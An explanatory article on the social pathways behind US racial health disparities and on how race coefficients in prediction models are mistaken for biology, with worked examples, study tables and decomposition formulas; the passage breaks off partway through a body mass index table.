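# Social causes of racial health disparities and how prediction models mistake them for biology

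## What a race variable records and what a model learns from it

Rates of illness and death in the United States differ by race, often widely. Life expectancy at birth in 2024 was 71.1 years for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 74.8 for Black Americans, 78.9 for White Americans, 81.8 for Hispanic Americans and 85.8 for Asian Americans, according to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). The relative gap is larger for deaths during or soon after pregnancy. *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026) reports 44.8 deaths per 100,000 live births for Black women, 18.1 for Asian women, 14.2 for White women and 12.1 for Hispanic women. A racial disparity is any difference in a health outcome between racial groups, whatever its cause, which could be income, air quality, medical care, genes or some mixture.

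Hospitals, insurers and researchers train prediction models on health records to estimate a person's probability of some outcome, such as a stroke within ten years. If race is one of the inputs, training assigns it a number, here called the race term. The race term would be the same whether the groups differed because of inherited biology or because one of them was poorer, but people often mistake it for a measurement of biology. Most research on this problem concerns Black and White people in the United States, so most of the evidence below does too.

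### How race gets into a health record

Race is a social category, usually self-reported or assigned in a record, that groups people by descent and appearance. *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, defines it as a sociopolitical construct that varies with history, politics and place. For example, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets the racial categories for US federal data, began in 1977 with four races and a separate entry for Hispanic origin. In 1997 it moved to five races and let people choose more than one. The National Academies point out that OMB warned in the 1997 text that its categories "are not anthropologically or scientifically based". In 2024 OMB merged race and ethnicity into a single question with seven answers, including a new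 one for Middle Eastern or North African.

Health data will mix old and new racial categories for years. The 2024 standards remain in force, but OMB (2026) has given agencies until March 2027 only to submit their plans for adopting them. Categories also differ between countries. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) note in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* that Brazilians treat race as more fluid than Americans do, and that Dutch statistics sort people by country of birth rather than by race, so a race term from an American model has no obvious meaning in Brazil or the Netherlands.

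The race in a person's record may be someone else's judgment. *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that federal policy since 1997 has preferred self-identification but has allowed an observer to decide where that is "more practical". For *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (2024), Freed, Bogan and colleagues asked 4,333 parents at three Michigan health systems for their child's race and compared the answers with the child's record. The parent's answer exactly matched the record for 41 to 78 percent of children, depending on the system. Using five or six broad groups raised agreement to between 79 and 88 percent. The researchers suggest that staff who feel awkward about asking may enter their best guess.

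These errors affected some groups more than others. When a record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97 percent of the time, but only 71 to 91 percent of the children whose parents identified them as Black were listed that way. One system offered a Middle Eastern option but recorded 33 of its 51 Middle Eastern children as White. Records are less accurate for children with more than one identity. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) found that records at a Kansas City children's hospital identified only 35 percent of them.

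Errors of this size can hide a real disparity or create a false one, and Cowden and colleagues think it is hard to predict which will happen. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found that the errors inflated Florida's rate of severe maternal illness among American Indian and Alaska Native women. The life expectancy figures above are already corrected for wrong entries on death certificates.

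A person's recorded race can change with their circumstances. Scientific American's *How to Study Racial Disparities* describes a 19-year survey of thousands of Americans in which 20 percent changed either the race they gave or the race that others assigned to them. Unemployment, imprisonment and an income below the poverty line all made people more likely to identify as Black. On death certificates, officials were more likely to classify homicide victims as Black, and people who died of cirrhosis as Native American, even after accounting for the race that relatives gave. So the race variable in a model's training data may already partly reflect poverty, or the outcome the model is meant to predict.

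Disease rates by race also depend on population counts, which could become less reliable. KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026) describes a federal rule, proposed in September 2026, that would bar questions about race and ethnicity from the US census. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports the concern that this would degrade the denominators of birth, death and disease rates. Hospitals could still record race, but it would be harder to calculate how common a disease is in each group.

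### Race and genetic ancestry

Genetic ancestry means the populations from which a person's DNA descends, as estimated from the genome. It overlaps loosely with race, because people assign race by descent and appearance, which are both related to ancestry. Gouveia and colleagues analysed the genomes of 230,016 unrelated participants in All of Us, a large American research programme. They found gradients of genetic variation rather than the separate clusters that would be expected if racial categories marked natural divisions. About 93 percent of the genetic variance lay within racial and ethnic groups.

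Black participants had on average 82.7 percent African and 14.3 percent European ancestry, but individuals varied widely, and about 1 percent had at least half European ancestry. Black participants' average African ancestry also differed by state, at 85.6 percent in South Carolina and 77.3 percent in California. Hispanic participants averaged about 50 percent European, 31 percent Native American and 13 percent African ancestry, and individuals had nearly every combination of the three.

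Ancestry can still matter to health, and some genetic variants cluster by region. The National Academies explain that sickle cell trait protects against malaria, so it is common where malaria has been common, across racial lines. Gouveia and colleagues also found that ancestry predicted height and body mass index after they adjusted for social and environmental factors. They could adjust only for factors in their data, so part of the association may still be social. Either way, substituting race for ancestry would lose information, because West-Central African and East African ancestry had opposite associations with body mass index and a single Black category averages them together.

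### Predicting an outcome and explaining it

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Any input correlated with the outcome will help, whether or not it causes the outcome. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospital room numbers. If one patient has an infection, the next occupant of the room may catch it, so a model can use the room number to predict who will fall ill. The prediction may be good even though the number does not cause infection and changing it would not protect the next patient.

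Explaining an outcome means saying what would happen if something were different, and good predictions alone do not show that. A race term can improve a model's predictions the way a room number does, by standing in for information the model lacks. A developer needs a few terms from epidemiology to work out what that information is.

A confounder is a factor that is associated with race but not caused by it, and that also affects the outcome. Family poverty at birth is the usual example. If it is more common in one racial group and raises the risk of childhood asthma, it will produce a racial gap in asthma.

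A mediator lies on the causal path from race to the outcome. If emergency staff are slower to treat Black patients with heart attacks, and more of those patients die as a result, the delay in treatment is a mediator.

The direct effect is the part of an association that does not pass through the mediators in the model. If a model of maternal death includes income and insurance as mediators, the racial gap that remains counts as direct, even if it comes from doctors dismissing women's symptoms, because the model has no variable for that. A direct effect therefore depends on which mediators the model includes, and it need not be biological.

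A proxy is a variable that stands in for another. In a model of diabetes risk, a postcode can be a proxy for race, and race can be a proxy for poverty.

The label is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict, and it may differ from the outcome people care about. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that use medical costs to represent a patient's need for care. The label in these models is spending, which is low for a sick person who cannot get to a doctor.

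### A disparity that consists entirely of poverty

A small invented example shows how a race term can arise where race does nothing. In group A, 40 percent of people are poor; in group B, 10 percent are. Poor people have a 20 percent risk of some disease and everyone else has a 5 percent risk. Race has no effect, so a poor person faces the same risk in either group. The risk in each group is then a weighted average:

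Group A: 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 5% = 8% + 3% = 11%

Group B: 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 2% + 4.5% = 6.5%

With 1,000 people in each group, the counts look like this.

| Group | People | Ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, poor | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| A, not poor | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| A, everyone | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| B, poor | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| B, not poor | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| B, everyone | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |

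A model given only race will predict a risk of 11 percent for each member of group A and 6.5 percent for each member of group B, a risk ratio of about 1.7. This correctly describes the two groups. With ten million records, the ratio would still be about 1.7, but with a narrower margin of error, and a researcher who looked at nothing else might become more confident that group membership itself matters.

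Now add poverty to the model, and suppose that the data record it perfectly. Among the poor the risk is 20 percent in both groups, a ratio of 1. Among everyone else it is 5 percent in both groups, again a ratio of 1. The race term has nothing left to account for. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives the same answer in its own units. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of illness divided by the chance of no illness:

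log-odds of disease = *a* + *b* × (poor) + *c* × (group A)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it does not. Without the poverty variable, *c* comes out at about 0.58, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.78. With it, *b* is about 1.56 and *c* is exactly zero. (If the data measure poverty badly, *c* does not reach zero, a complication that belongs with the tests for residual confounding.)

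The model with race alone is also worse for individuals, even though its group averages are accurate. It assigns everyone in group A a risk of 11 percent, but nobody in the example has that risk. Suppose a clinic offers a diagnostic test to anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 percent. If the clinic uses race alone, it tests all 1,000 people in group A, including 600 whose true risk is 5 percent, and finds 110 cases. It does not test the 100 poor people in group B, whose true risk is 20 percent. If it uses poverty instead, it tests the 500 poor people across both groups, including those in group B, and finds 100 cases, nearly as many with half the tests.

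A similar pattern appears in real data, though less cleanly. Were and colleagues cite a model of deaths in hospital, by Segar and colleagues, whose predictions for Black patients improved once it included social information such as income, wealth, education, language and location. The improvement shows that the social data supplied information about Black patients that the model had lacked, but not that social factors explain the whole racial gap in those deaths.

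### Three ways to misuse the race term

It is a mistake to interpret the race term as a biological effect. In the example, this would mean publishing the ratio of 1.7 as evidence that members of group A are inherently more susceptible. The National Academies warn against treating group associations as causal explanations, and add that a difference in how common a disease is does not imply a difference in biological mechanism. The later harm, which is easy to overlook, is that researchers look for a gene while the poverty that made 110 people ill instead of 65 goes unaddressed.

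A clinician can also act on the race term as if it were biology, whether or not a published paper claims that it is. A doctor who thinks of sickle cell as a Black disease may not test a patient of Mediterranean or Indian descent, and so miss the diagnosis. The same habit can delay treatment, because a doctor who expects a Black patient to have high blood pressure may see less reason to ask whether the patient can afford the pills.

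Race correction changes the output of a clinical calculator or guideline according to the patient's race, as kidney equations did for years. Once it is built in, it can affect care whatever clinicians believe about race. Suppose a formula treats a group's poorer average result as normal for that group. Its members must then be sicker than other people to qualify for a referral, so they start treatment later and do worse. Their worse outcomes go into the records that train the next model. This helps to perpetuate the disparity, and each new dataset seems to confirm the correction.

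Race appears in clinical guidance often enough to make this a practical concern. The National Academies cite a review of 414 guidelines for treating children, 30 percent of which used race or ethnicity terms, often in harmful ways. They do not conclude that developers should remove race everywhere. Removing it has trade-offs that vary with the population and the outcome, and these have to be measured in each case.

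## List the pathways that link race to illness

In the invented example, poverty was the only link between group membership and disease, and the data recorded it perfectly. Real disparities arise through many pathways at once, and health records miss several of them. Listing the pathways before fitting a model helps because software treats income, blood pressure and marital status as interchangeable columns. Developers who have already seen the coefficients will also be tempted to keep the variables that give the answer they want.

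### Work backwards from the outcome

Epidemiologists draw a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The simplest method is to start with the outcome and keep asking what produced it. High blood pressure is one cause of stroke. Blood pressure may stay high because nobody treats it, perhaps because the patient has no regular doctor, perhaps because the patient's job came without insurance. One chain in the diagram would then be:

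hiring discrimination → job without insurance → no regular doctor → untreated high blood pressure → stroke

An arrow from race represents how employers, landlords, lenders and doctors have treated people in that category, and what their parents could pass on to them. Each arrow needs a mechanism, a variable that would measure it and an age at which it acts. The diagram should include steps that the data do not record, such as hiring discrimination, because their effects may appear in the race term. Some arrows also run from illness to social conditions, since a stroke can make a person lose their job. Labeling each variable with an age separates the two directions. For example, employment at 40 can affect a stroke at 55, which can affect employment at 56.

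Batterson, Goldenberg and colleagues (2025) took roughly this approach in *The impact of neighborhood-level racial and economic segregation on low-risk cesarean delivery*, which covered 385,825 low-risk first births in California. In these births, 30.7 percent of Black mothers and 25.0 percent of White mothers had caesareans. The team drew candidate diagrams and sorted the possible mediators into socioeconomic factors (such as schooling and insurance), quality of care (such as prenatal visits and induction of labour) and the mother's own health (weight, hypertension, diabetes). Being overweight or obese accounted for about a fifth of the gap between Black and White mothers, and hypertension for 6 to 10 percent. The birth certificates and hospital records had no variable for how staff decided to operate.

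### Income and wealth

Income pays for a household's rent, food and medicine each month, and wealth, its assets minus its debts, lets it keep paying for them after a lost job or a large hospital bill. *Racial/ethnic differences in the relationship between wealth and health across young adulthood* attributes the racial wealth gap partly to smaller inheritances and partly to redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods.

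The racial wealth gap is large and has recently grown. In 2025 the median White household had $332,100 and the median Black household $36,800, according to *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026). Hispanic households had $79,600 and Asian households $677,600. Black families' median income also fell, while the national median rose 7 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026).

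*Association Between Racial Wealth Inequities and Racial Disparities in Longevity* (Himmelstein, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) followed 33,501 US-born Black and White adults aged 50 or over. During follow-up, Black participants died at a rate 26 percent higher than White participants of the same age, sex and household type (a hazard ratio of 1.26). Adjusting for schooling lowered the ratio to 1.12, adjusting for income lowered it to 1.09, and adjusting for wealth lowered it to 1.00, meaning no difference. A developer who has only income data can therefore expect a racial gap that wealth data might have closed.

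### Segregation and the neighbourhood

*Residential Racial Isolation and Spatial Patterning of Hypertension in Durham, North Carolina* describes the usual mechanism, in which segregation concentrates poverty and poor physical and social surroundings in the places where Black people live. Northwestern University's *Segregation Linked to Elevated Blood Pressure* describes a test of this in more than 2,000 African American adults. Their systolic blood pressure (the upper number) fell by one to five points when they moved to less segregated neighbourhoods. Because the study compared the same people before and after moving, fixed traits such as their genes can't explain the drop, but other changes that came with the move, such as a better job, could.

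Batterson and colleagues used a common index of segregation, calculated for each census tract, a small area that the census uses for counting people:

index = (*A* − *P*) / *T*

A tract's score is its number of high-income White residents minus its number of low-income Black residents, divided by its total population, and ranges from −1 to 1. A tract of 1,000 people with 300 high-income White residents and 100 low-income Black residents scores 0.2. Batterson and colleagues divided the tracts into three bands by score. Black mothers' risk of a caesarean was 34 percent higher than White mothers' in the most disadvantaged band and 40 percent higher in the most advantaged, so moving everyone to a better neighbourhood would probably not have closed this gap.

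Deprived neighbourhoods also affect their White residents. *Neighborhood-Level Disparities in Hypertension Prevalence and Treatment Among Middle-Aged Adults* reports high rates of hypertension among White patients in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods in Cuyahoga County, Ohio. Living among one's own racial or ethnic group can protect health. *A systematic review of co-ethnic exposure and cardiometabolic outcomes* includes research that found less cardiovascular disease among older Black adults in Connecticut and North Carolina in counties with a larger Black population. A deprivation index and a segregation index therefore measure different things, and a model may need both.

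### Pollution and work hazards

*The geography of American longevity* notes that factories, highways and contaminated land lie disproportionately near poor and marginalised communities, so residents breathe and drink more pollution. Work also exposes people to hazards such as dust, heat, chemicals and infection. *A Critical Literature Review of Health Inequalities* cites a finding that Black healthcare workers in England had a 110 percent higher risk of COVID-19 infection than their White colleagues during the second wave of the pandemic. Both groups worked in healthcare, so a variable that recorded only industry would not have captured this difference. The data would need to include each worker's job and, ideally, their tasks.

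### Food and housing

People who cannot reliably afford food may go without nutrients or fill up on cheap, unhealthy meals. Bundy, Mills and colleagues (2023), in *Social determinants of health and premature death among adults in the USA*, found that adults with any food insecurity died before age 75 at 1.20 times the rate of others, after adjustment for seven other social factors. Where people live also affects what they can buy. According to *Structural and social determinants of health*, a review of research from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), participants with healthier food environments nearby ate better, and the association was twice as strong among Black participants as among White ones.

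Housing can affect health through cold, damp, crowding and the threat of eviction. Large surveys often record only whether people own their homes. In Bundy and colleagues' data, ownership made little difference after they adjusted for the other factors. That is weak evidence against the pathway, since housing quality varies widely among both owners and tenants.

### Insurance, access and the quality of treatment

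People without insurance or a regular doctor may put off care until a disease is advanced. The variables used to measure this pathway need careful interpretation. In Bundy and colleagues' data, people without private insurance had 1.35 times the rate of early death, but this group included both the uninsured and everyone on a government programme. Some people qualify for those programmes because they are poor or disabled. The researchers doubt that public insurance raises mortality, and note that expanding Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, has been associated with fewer deaths.

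Patients who reach a doctor may still receive worse treatment. In Cuyahoga County, gaps in hypertension treatment followed the geographic pattern of historical segregation. But recorded treatment does not always account for a disparity. *Differential Colorectal Cancer Mortality Across Racial and Ethnic Groups* (2025) attributes 46.6 percent of Black patients' excess mortality to socioeconomic status and reports no evidence that differences in treatment contributed. A variable for whether a patient had surgery does not measure how soon or how well the surgeon operated, so this result leaves part of the pathway untested.

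### Discrimination and chronic stress

The weathering hypothesis, which *Attending an Historically Black College or University and all-cause mortality* attributes to Geronimus, holds that repeated stress wears down Black Americans' bodies and ages them early. The proposed biological steps are stress hormones and inflammation. An outcome can therefore have a social origin even if every stage involves measurable biology.

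*Cumulative Lifespan Stress, Inflammation, and Racial Disparities in Mortality* (Spears, Gorelik and colleagues, January 2026) tested this idea in 1,554 adults in the St Louis area. By the end of 2023, 25.3 percent of the Black participants and 11.9 percent of the White participants had died. The researchers combined childhood maltreatment, trauma, stressful events, discrimination, income and education into one stress score, and measured two markers of inflammation in the blood. Stress and inflammation together accounted for 49.3 percent of the difference in survival time between the two groups.

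The study's coefficients suggest roughly how the gap divides among pathways. About a quarter ran through inflammation that the stress score did not predict, 14 percent through stress without inflammation, and only 9 percent through the full sequence from stress to inflammation to death. Because the score includes income and education, the stress pathway overlaps with the economic one. The result is consistent with the weathering hypothesis and with several others.

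### Behaviours and conditions

Most of these pathways lead to illness through risk factors such as smoking, inactivity, obesity, diabetes and high blood pressure. Clinical models usually include some of these factors, and a developer may assume that they account for the social causes behind them.

A 2023 cohort study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* tested how far that is true for deaths from cardiovascular disease. I.M. Matters' *Social determinants of health associated with higher CVD mortality rates* summarises it. The researchers linked national health survey data on 50,808 adults to death records and counted 2,589 cardiovascular deaths over an average of 9.4 years. They then adjusted for one set of factors at a time.

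| Adjustment | Hazard ratio, Black compared with White | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment for risk factors | 1.54 | 1.34 to 1.77 |
| Metabolic factors, such as obesity, hypertension and diabetes | 1.34 | 1.16 to 1.55 |
| Behavioural factors, such as smoking, inactivity and sleep | 1.31 | 1.15 to 1.50 |
| Social factors, such as employment, income, food and housing | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.21 |

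Adjusting for metabolic factors left nearly two-thirds of the excess unexplained. If a model included each patient's weight, diabetes status and blood pressure but nothing about their circumstances, a race term could still account for much of the excess.

An older study of 139,406 African American, Native Hawaiian, Japanese American, Latino and White adults seems to disagree. Henderson, Haiman and colleagues (2007) titled it *Established Risk Factors Account for Most of the Racial Differences* in cardiovascular mortality. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If poverty causes hypertension and hypertension causes death, either variable can account for the same deaths, so the shares credited to each may add up to more than 100 percent.

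In *Disparities in cardiovascular disease in black and white Americans*, Mousavi and Batty (2025) used the same survey to compare people who were already at low risk. Among people with normal blood pressure, they found a hazard ratio of 1.58, about the same as in the whole sample. They conclude that the gap largely disappeared among people with favourable social circumstances, but their figures support this less well than they suggest. They counted five possible advantages, such as a job or some college education. The ratio was 1.09 among people with one advantage, 0.99 among those with two, and 1.31 among those with three or more, with an interval from 0.81 to 2.12 for the last group. This is stronger evidence for similar death rates among Black and White people with few advantages than for a closing gap among the well-off.

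### Why social position outlasts particular diseases

The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan proposed in 1995 that social position is a "fundamental cause" of disease. People with more money, knowledge, power and useful connections can use them to protect themselves from whatever is dangerous at the time. They could get cleaner water when cholera was a leading killer, and they could get treatment for high blood pressure once doctors had one. Closing one pathway from poverty to illness therefore does not end the association for long, because new diseases and treatments open others.

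Changes over time give the theory some support. Mousavi and Batty note that Black Americans had lower rates of vascular disease than White Americans until the pattern reversed in 1989. Inherited susceptibility does not change that fast, but under the theory, people with more resources should benefit first from better prevention and treatment. COVID-19 was a new disease, and in England it soon affected Black people more severely, even after adjustment for clinical risk factors. Bundy and colleagues found that the social factors they studied predicted deaths from cardiovascular disease, cancer and other causes to a similar degree.

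The theory does not predict how large the disparity in a given disease should be. *Stolen Lives*, a review of the case for redress, cites some research in which wealth explains nearly all of the gap in mortality between Black and White Americans, and other research in which economic variables explain little of the disparity in heart conditions. The theory also implies that a developer's list of mediators will go out of date. Adjusting for smoking and blood pressure accounts for two of the ways social position affects health now, but a model trained on those data may miss the ways that matter in ten years.

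### Can social factors account for the whole gap?

Bundy and colleagues tried to account for the entire difference in early death between Black and White adults. They used national surveys from 1999 to 2018, with 48,170 adults aged 20 to 74, and followed them through death records until the end of 2019. Half had at least 9.7 years of follow-up, and 3,194 died before they reached 75. Black adults died early at 1.59 times the rate of White adults. Adjusting for eight social factors reduced the ratio to 1.00 (interval 0.91 to 1.10).

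The researchers also estimated how much of the gap each factor accounted for.

| Factor | Black adults affected | White adults affected | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family income below three times the poverty line | 67.2% | 41.0% | 23.6% |
| No private health insurance | 49.7% | 28.3% | 18.8% |
| Not married or living with a partner | 55.8% | 32.4% | 18.1% |
| Not working, studying or retired | 26.3% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
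| Did not finish high school | 22.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Food insecurity | 34.9% | 15.4% | 9.4% |
| Does not own a home | 52.9% | 25.4% | 2.4% |
| No regular source of care | 24.4% | 17.1% | 0.0% |

In other cohorts, adjustment did not fully close the mortality gap. Beydoun, Beydoun and colleagues (2016), in *Racial disparities in adult all-cause and cause-specific mortality among us adults*, used an earlier round of the same survey and still found higher death rates among Black adults after adjusting for age, sex and income. In MESA, which followed 6,814 adults for nearly 16 years, Black participants' excess mortality fell from 34 percent to 16 percent after adjustment for income, neighbourhood wealth, education and insurance, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Social Determinants of Health Are Important Contributors to Mortality Disparities in U.S* (2022). Bundy and colleagues also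 adjusted for employment and marriage, which may be one reason their gap closed completely.

### Groups that live longer than their incomes predict

Hispanic adults in Bundy and colleagues' sample had lower incomes and less schooling than White adults, but died early at 0.84 times the rate. Adjusting for the social factors removed another disparity but widened this one, lowering the ratio to 0.50.

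Migration probably explains some of this. Healthy people may be more likely to migrate, and U.S. death records miss anyone who leaves and dies abroad. In *Social Determinants of Health and Cumulative Incidence of Mortality among U.S. Adults* (2024), Claudel and Verma found that people born in the United States died at 3.44 times the rate of recent immigrants, with a wide interval (1.42 to 8.34). MESA's Hispanic and Chinese participants had the lowest mortality in that study, and among those born abroad, less time in the country was associated with a lower risk of cardiovascular death. Bundy and colleagues suggest that social habits and cultural values may also protect Hispanic adults.

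A list of pathways made for one comparison will not fit every group. Qi, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Premature Death Attributable to Social Determinants of Health Among Asian Americans*, added limited English to the usual factors in a study of 3,888 Asian adults. A model that omits country of birth, years in the country or language may assign their effects to the ethnicity term.

### When the illness came first

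Illness can cause people to lose their jobs, their private insurance and sometimes their marriages. Suppose that 20 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B have an inherited disease, and that the groups otherwise live in the same conditions. Everyone with the disease stops working and has a 30 percent risk of dying early. Everyone else works and has a 5 percent risk. The overall risk of dying early is then 10 percent in group A and 7.5 percent in group B. Because workers have the same risk in both groups, as do people who don't work, adjusting for employment removes the whole gap, even though the inherited disease caused all of it.

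This objection applies to Bundy and colleagues' result. They counted everyone who was not working, studying or retired as "unemployed", so this group, a fifth of the sample, included people too ill to work. In their table, employment, insurance and marital status together account for about 53 percent of the gap.

Claudel and Verma's data help show whether disadvantage leads to illness or illness leads to disadvantage, because they cover only the 11,413 survey participants who had no major chronic disease at the start. Among these adults, people below the poverty line died at 2.48 times the rate of those with the highest incomes. People who had not finished high school died at 2.22 times the rate of those with education beyond high school, and people with food insecurity died at 1.73 times the rate of those without it. Employment and insurance were no longer statistically significant predictors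 of death, as one would expect if illness had produced much of their apparent effect in the wider population. The evidence is limited, since only 275 participants died and the researchers did not test marital status or how much of the racial gap each factor explained.

Chronic disease is less likely to affect people's schooling than their wealth, since most people finish school long before they develop one. Himmelstein and colleagues tried to limit the effect of illness on their wealth measure by taking it when participants entered the study, but the participants were then 59 on average, and some would already have spent savings on an illness.

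The evidence that poverty, schooling and food affect mortality is therefore fairly strong, but there is weaker evidence that social causes account for the whole racial gap. In *Study finds that eight factors put Black adults at greater risk* (2023), Yawn quotes Jiang He, corresponding author on Bundy and colleagues' paper, as saying the results demonstrated that racial disparities in health are "social, not biological". An adjusted ratio of 1.00 cannot demonstrate this, because illness can change some of the variables used in the adjustment.

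### A table to start from

The table below lists variables that could go into a first draft of a diagram. The last column gives a rule of thumb for American hospital records, which a developer should check against their own data. Many health organisations have begun to ask patients about social needs, as Claudel and Verma note, but only patients who come in can answer.

| Pathway | Variable to look for | When in life it acts | Do health records usually hold it? |
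|---|---|---|---|
| Family poverty | Parents' income, schooling or occupation | Before birth and in childhood | Almost never |
| Schooling | Highest level completed | Childhood to early adulthood | Rarely; US birth certificates give the mother's |
| Income | Household income relative to the poverty line | Throughout life | Rarely |
| Wealth | Assets minus debts | Throughout life, including through inheritance | Almost never |
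| Segregation and neighbourhood | Address linked to segregation and deprivation indices | Throughout life | Current address, yes; earlier addresses, seldom |
| Pollution | Address linked to air and water measurements | From before birth | Only through the address |
| Work hazards | Occupation, tasks and years in the job | Working age | Rarely, and often only in free text |
| Food and housing | Answers to screening questions; housing conditions | Throughout life | Sometimes |
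| Insurance and access | Type of insurance, gaps in cover, regular doctor | Throughout life | Type of insurance, yes; gaps and missed care, poorly |
| Quality of treatment | Tests, prescriptions and time to treatment | Once symptoms or risk factors appear | What staff did, yes; what they failed to offer, no |
| Discrimination and stress | Questionnaires; markers of inflammation | From childhood | Questionnaires, no; markers, only if a doctor ordered them |
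| Migration and language | Country of birth, years in the country, preferred language | From arrival | Language, often; the others, seldom |
| Behaviours | Smoking, exercise, diet and sleep | From adolescence | Smoking, usually; the others, seldom |
| Conditions | Blood pressure, weight, blood sugar and diagnoses | Mostly from middle age | Yes, for people who see a doctor |

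## Choose what to adjust for and read the race coefficient

A causal diagram shows which variables might matter, but a developer still has to choose which to include in the model. The race coefficient, a regression's race term, means something different with each choice. In Himmelstein and colleagues' study, the excess death rate for the same Black participants was 26, 12, 9 or 0 percent, depending on which variables the model adjusted for.

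### Start from the question

| Question | Adjust for | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How much do outcomes differ between the groups? | Age and sex | Everything else |
| Do hospitals treat equally ill patients differently? | Clinical need | Income, schooling, insurance |
| What disparity would remain if childhood circumstances were equal? | Family and neighbourhood status in childhood | Adult status and later illness |
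| What would remain if adult circumstances were equal too? | Childhood and adult status | Illnesses that result from them |
| Who will fall ill? | Whatever improves the prediction | Any causal reading of the coefficients |

The second row follows the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, which defines a health care disparity as a difference in quality that does not come from patients' health, clinical needs or preferences. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* (Choi, 2024) applies this definition to 5,380 intensive care patients. About 36.4 percent of Black patients and 38.3 percent of White patients had a catheter passed into the heart to measure pressures there. White patients tended to have lower blood pressure, which is a clinical reason for the procedure, so the analysis should adjust for blood pressure. But if Black patients missed the procedure because fewer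 of them had private insurance, that is part of the disparity, and adjusting for insurance would hide it.

Leaving insurance out of the model only partly solves the problem, because insurance and health are correlated, so adjusting for health also shifts insurance. Choi therefore weights patients so that the groups match on everything, then reverses the part of the weighting that changed their social circumstances. Each group keeps its own mix of incomes and insurance, while people in similar circumstances have comparable health across groups. Choi accepts that this is only one way to apply the definition. Which differences are fair is a moral judgment, and a developer should write that judgment down before fitting any model.

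### Childhood status and adult status

The same social variable can be a confounder or a mediator, depending on the person's age when it was measured. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that socioeconomic status at birth may confound the association between race and health, because earlier history produced it. A person's own race did not make their parents poor. By adulthood, employers, schools and landlords have had decades to respond to the person's race, so adult status is usually a mediator.

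VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) used this distinction in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*. They read the race coefficient in three steps:

1. With race alone in the model, the coefficient is the observed disparity.
2. With family and neighbourhood status in childhood added, it is the disparity that would remain if Black children had grown up in the same mix of circumstances as White children.
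3. With adult status added as well, it is the disparity that would remain if Black adults also had the same mix of adult circumstances as White adults from similar childhoods.

This reading requires imagining a change in a person's schooling, income or neighbourhood, which governments and employers can alter, rather than a change in their race.

### The formulas

Suppose a researcher compares group A with a better-off group B among people with the same childhood circumstances *x*. *Y* is the outcome and *m* is a level of adult status, such as poor or not poor. E[*Y* | A, *x*] is the average outcome in group A, and P(*m* | B, *x*) is the share of group B at level *m*. The sums (Σ) run over all levels of *m*.

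Total disparity = E[*Y* | A, *x*] − E[*Y* | B, *x*]

Remaining disparity = Σ E[*Y* | A, *x*, *m*] × P(*m* | B, *x*) − E[*Y* | B, *x*]

Mediated disparity = Σ E[*Y* | A, *x*, *m*] × [P(*m* | A, *x*) − P(*m* | B, *x*)]

The remaining disparity is the gap that would be left if group A had group B's distribution of adult status but kept its own average outcome at each level. The mediated disparity is how much this change would reduce the gap, so the two add up to the total disparity.

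In an invented example, 40 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B are poor. People who are not poor have an average systolic blood pressure of 120 in both groups. Poverty adds 10 points in group A but 5 in group B, perhaps because poor members of group A live in worse housing. The averages are 124 and 120.5, a total disparity of 3.5 points. If only 10 percent of group A were poor, its average would fall by 3 points to 121, so the mediated disparity is 3 points and the remaining disparity is 0.5.

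A regression can give the same answer if it includes an interaction, a term that lets the effect of poverty differ between groups:

average *Y* = *a* + *b* × (group A) + *c* × *x* + *d* × *m* + *e* × (group A) × *m*

Remaining disparity = *b* + *e* × (average *m* in group B)

Mediated disparity = (*d* + *e*) × (average *m* in group A − average *m* in group B)

Here *b* is 0 and *d* and *e* are both 5, so the formulas give 0.5 and 3 again. A reader who looked only at the race coefficient *b* would wrongly conclude that no disparity remained, because *b* describes only people who are not poor. Without an interaction (*e* = 0), *b* is the remaining disparity, and the mediated disparity is the amount by which the race coefficient falls when adult status is added to the model. This shortcut works for linear models, but in logistic regression, adding a variable can change an odds ratio for purely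 mathematical reasons, so it is safer to calculate and average predicted risks.

Software usually treats one racial group as the reference. If the model includes interactions with race, the main coefficient for income or pollution then describes only that group. Kowal (2024), in *Regression with race-modifiers*, proposes a coding that weights each group by its share of the data. The main coefficients then describe the whole sample, and adding the interactions hardly changes them.

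### Body mass index in Black and White women

VanderWeele and Robinson applied their reading to the difference in average body mass index between Black and White women.

| Variables in the model | Gap, in units of body mass index | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.74 | |
| Plus mother's education | 3.54 | −0.20 |
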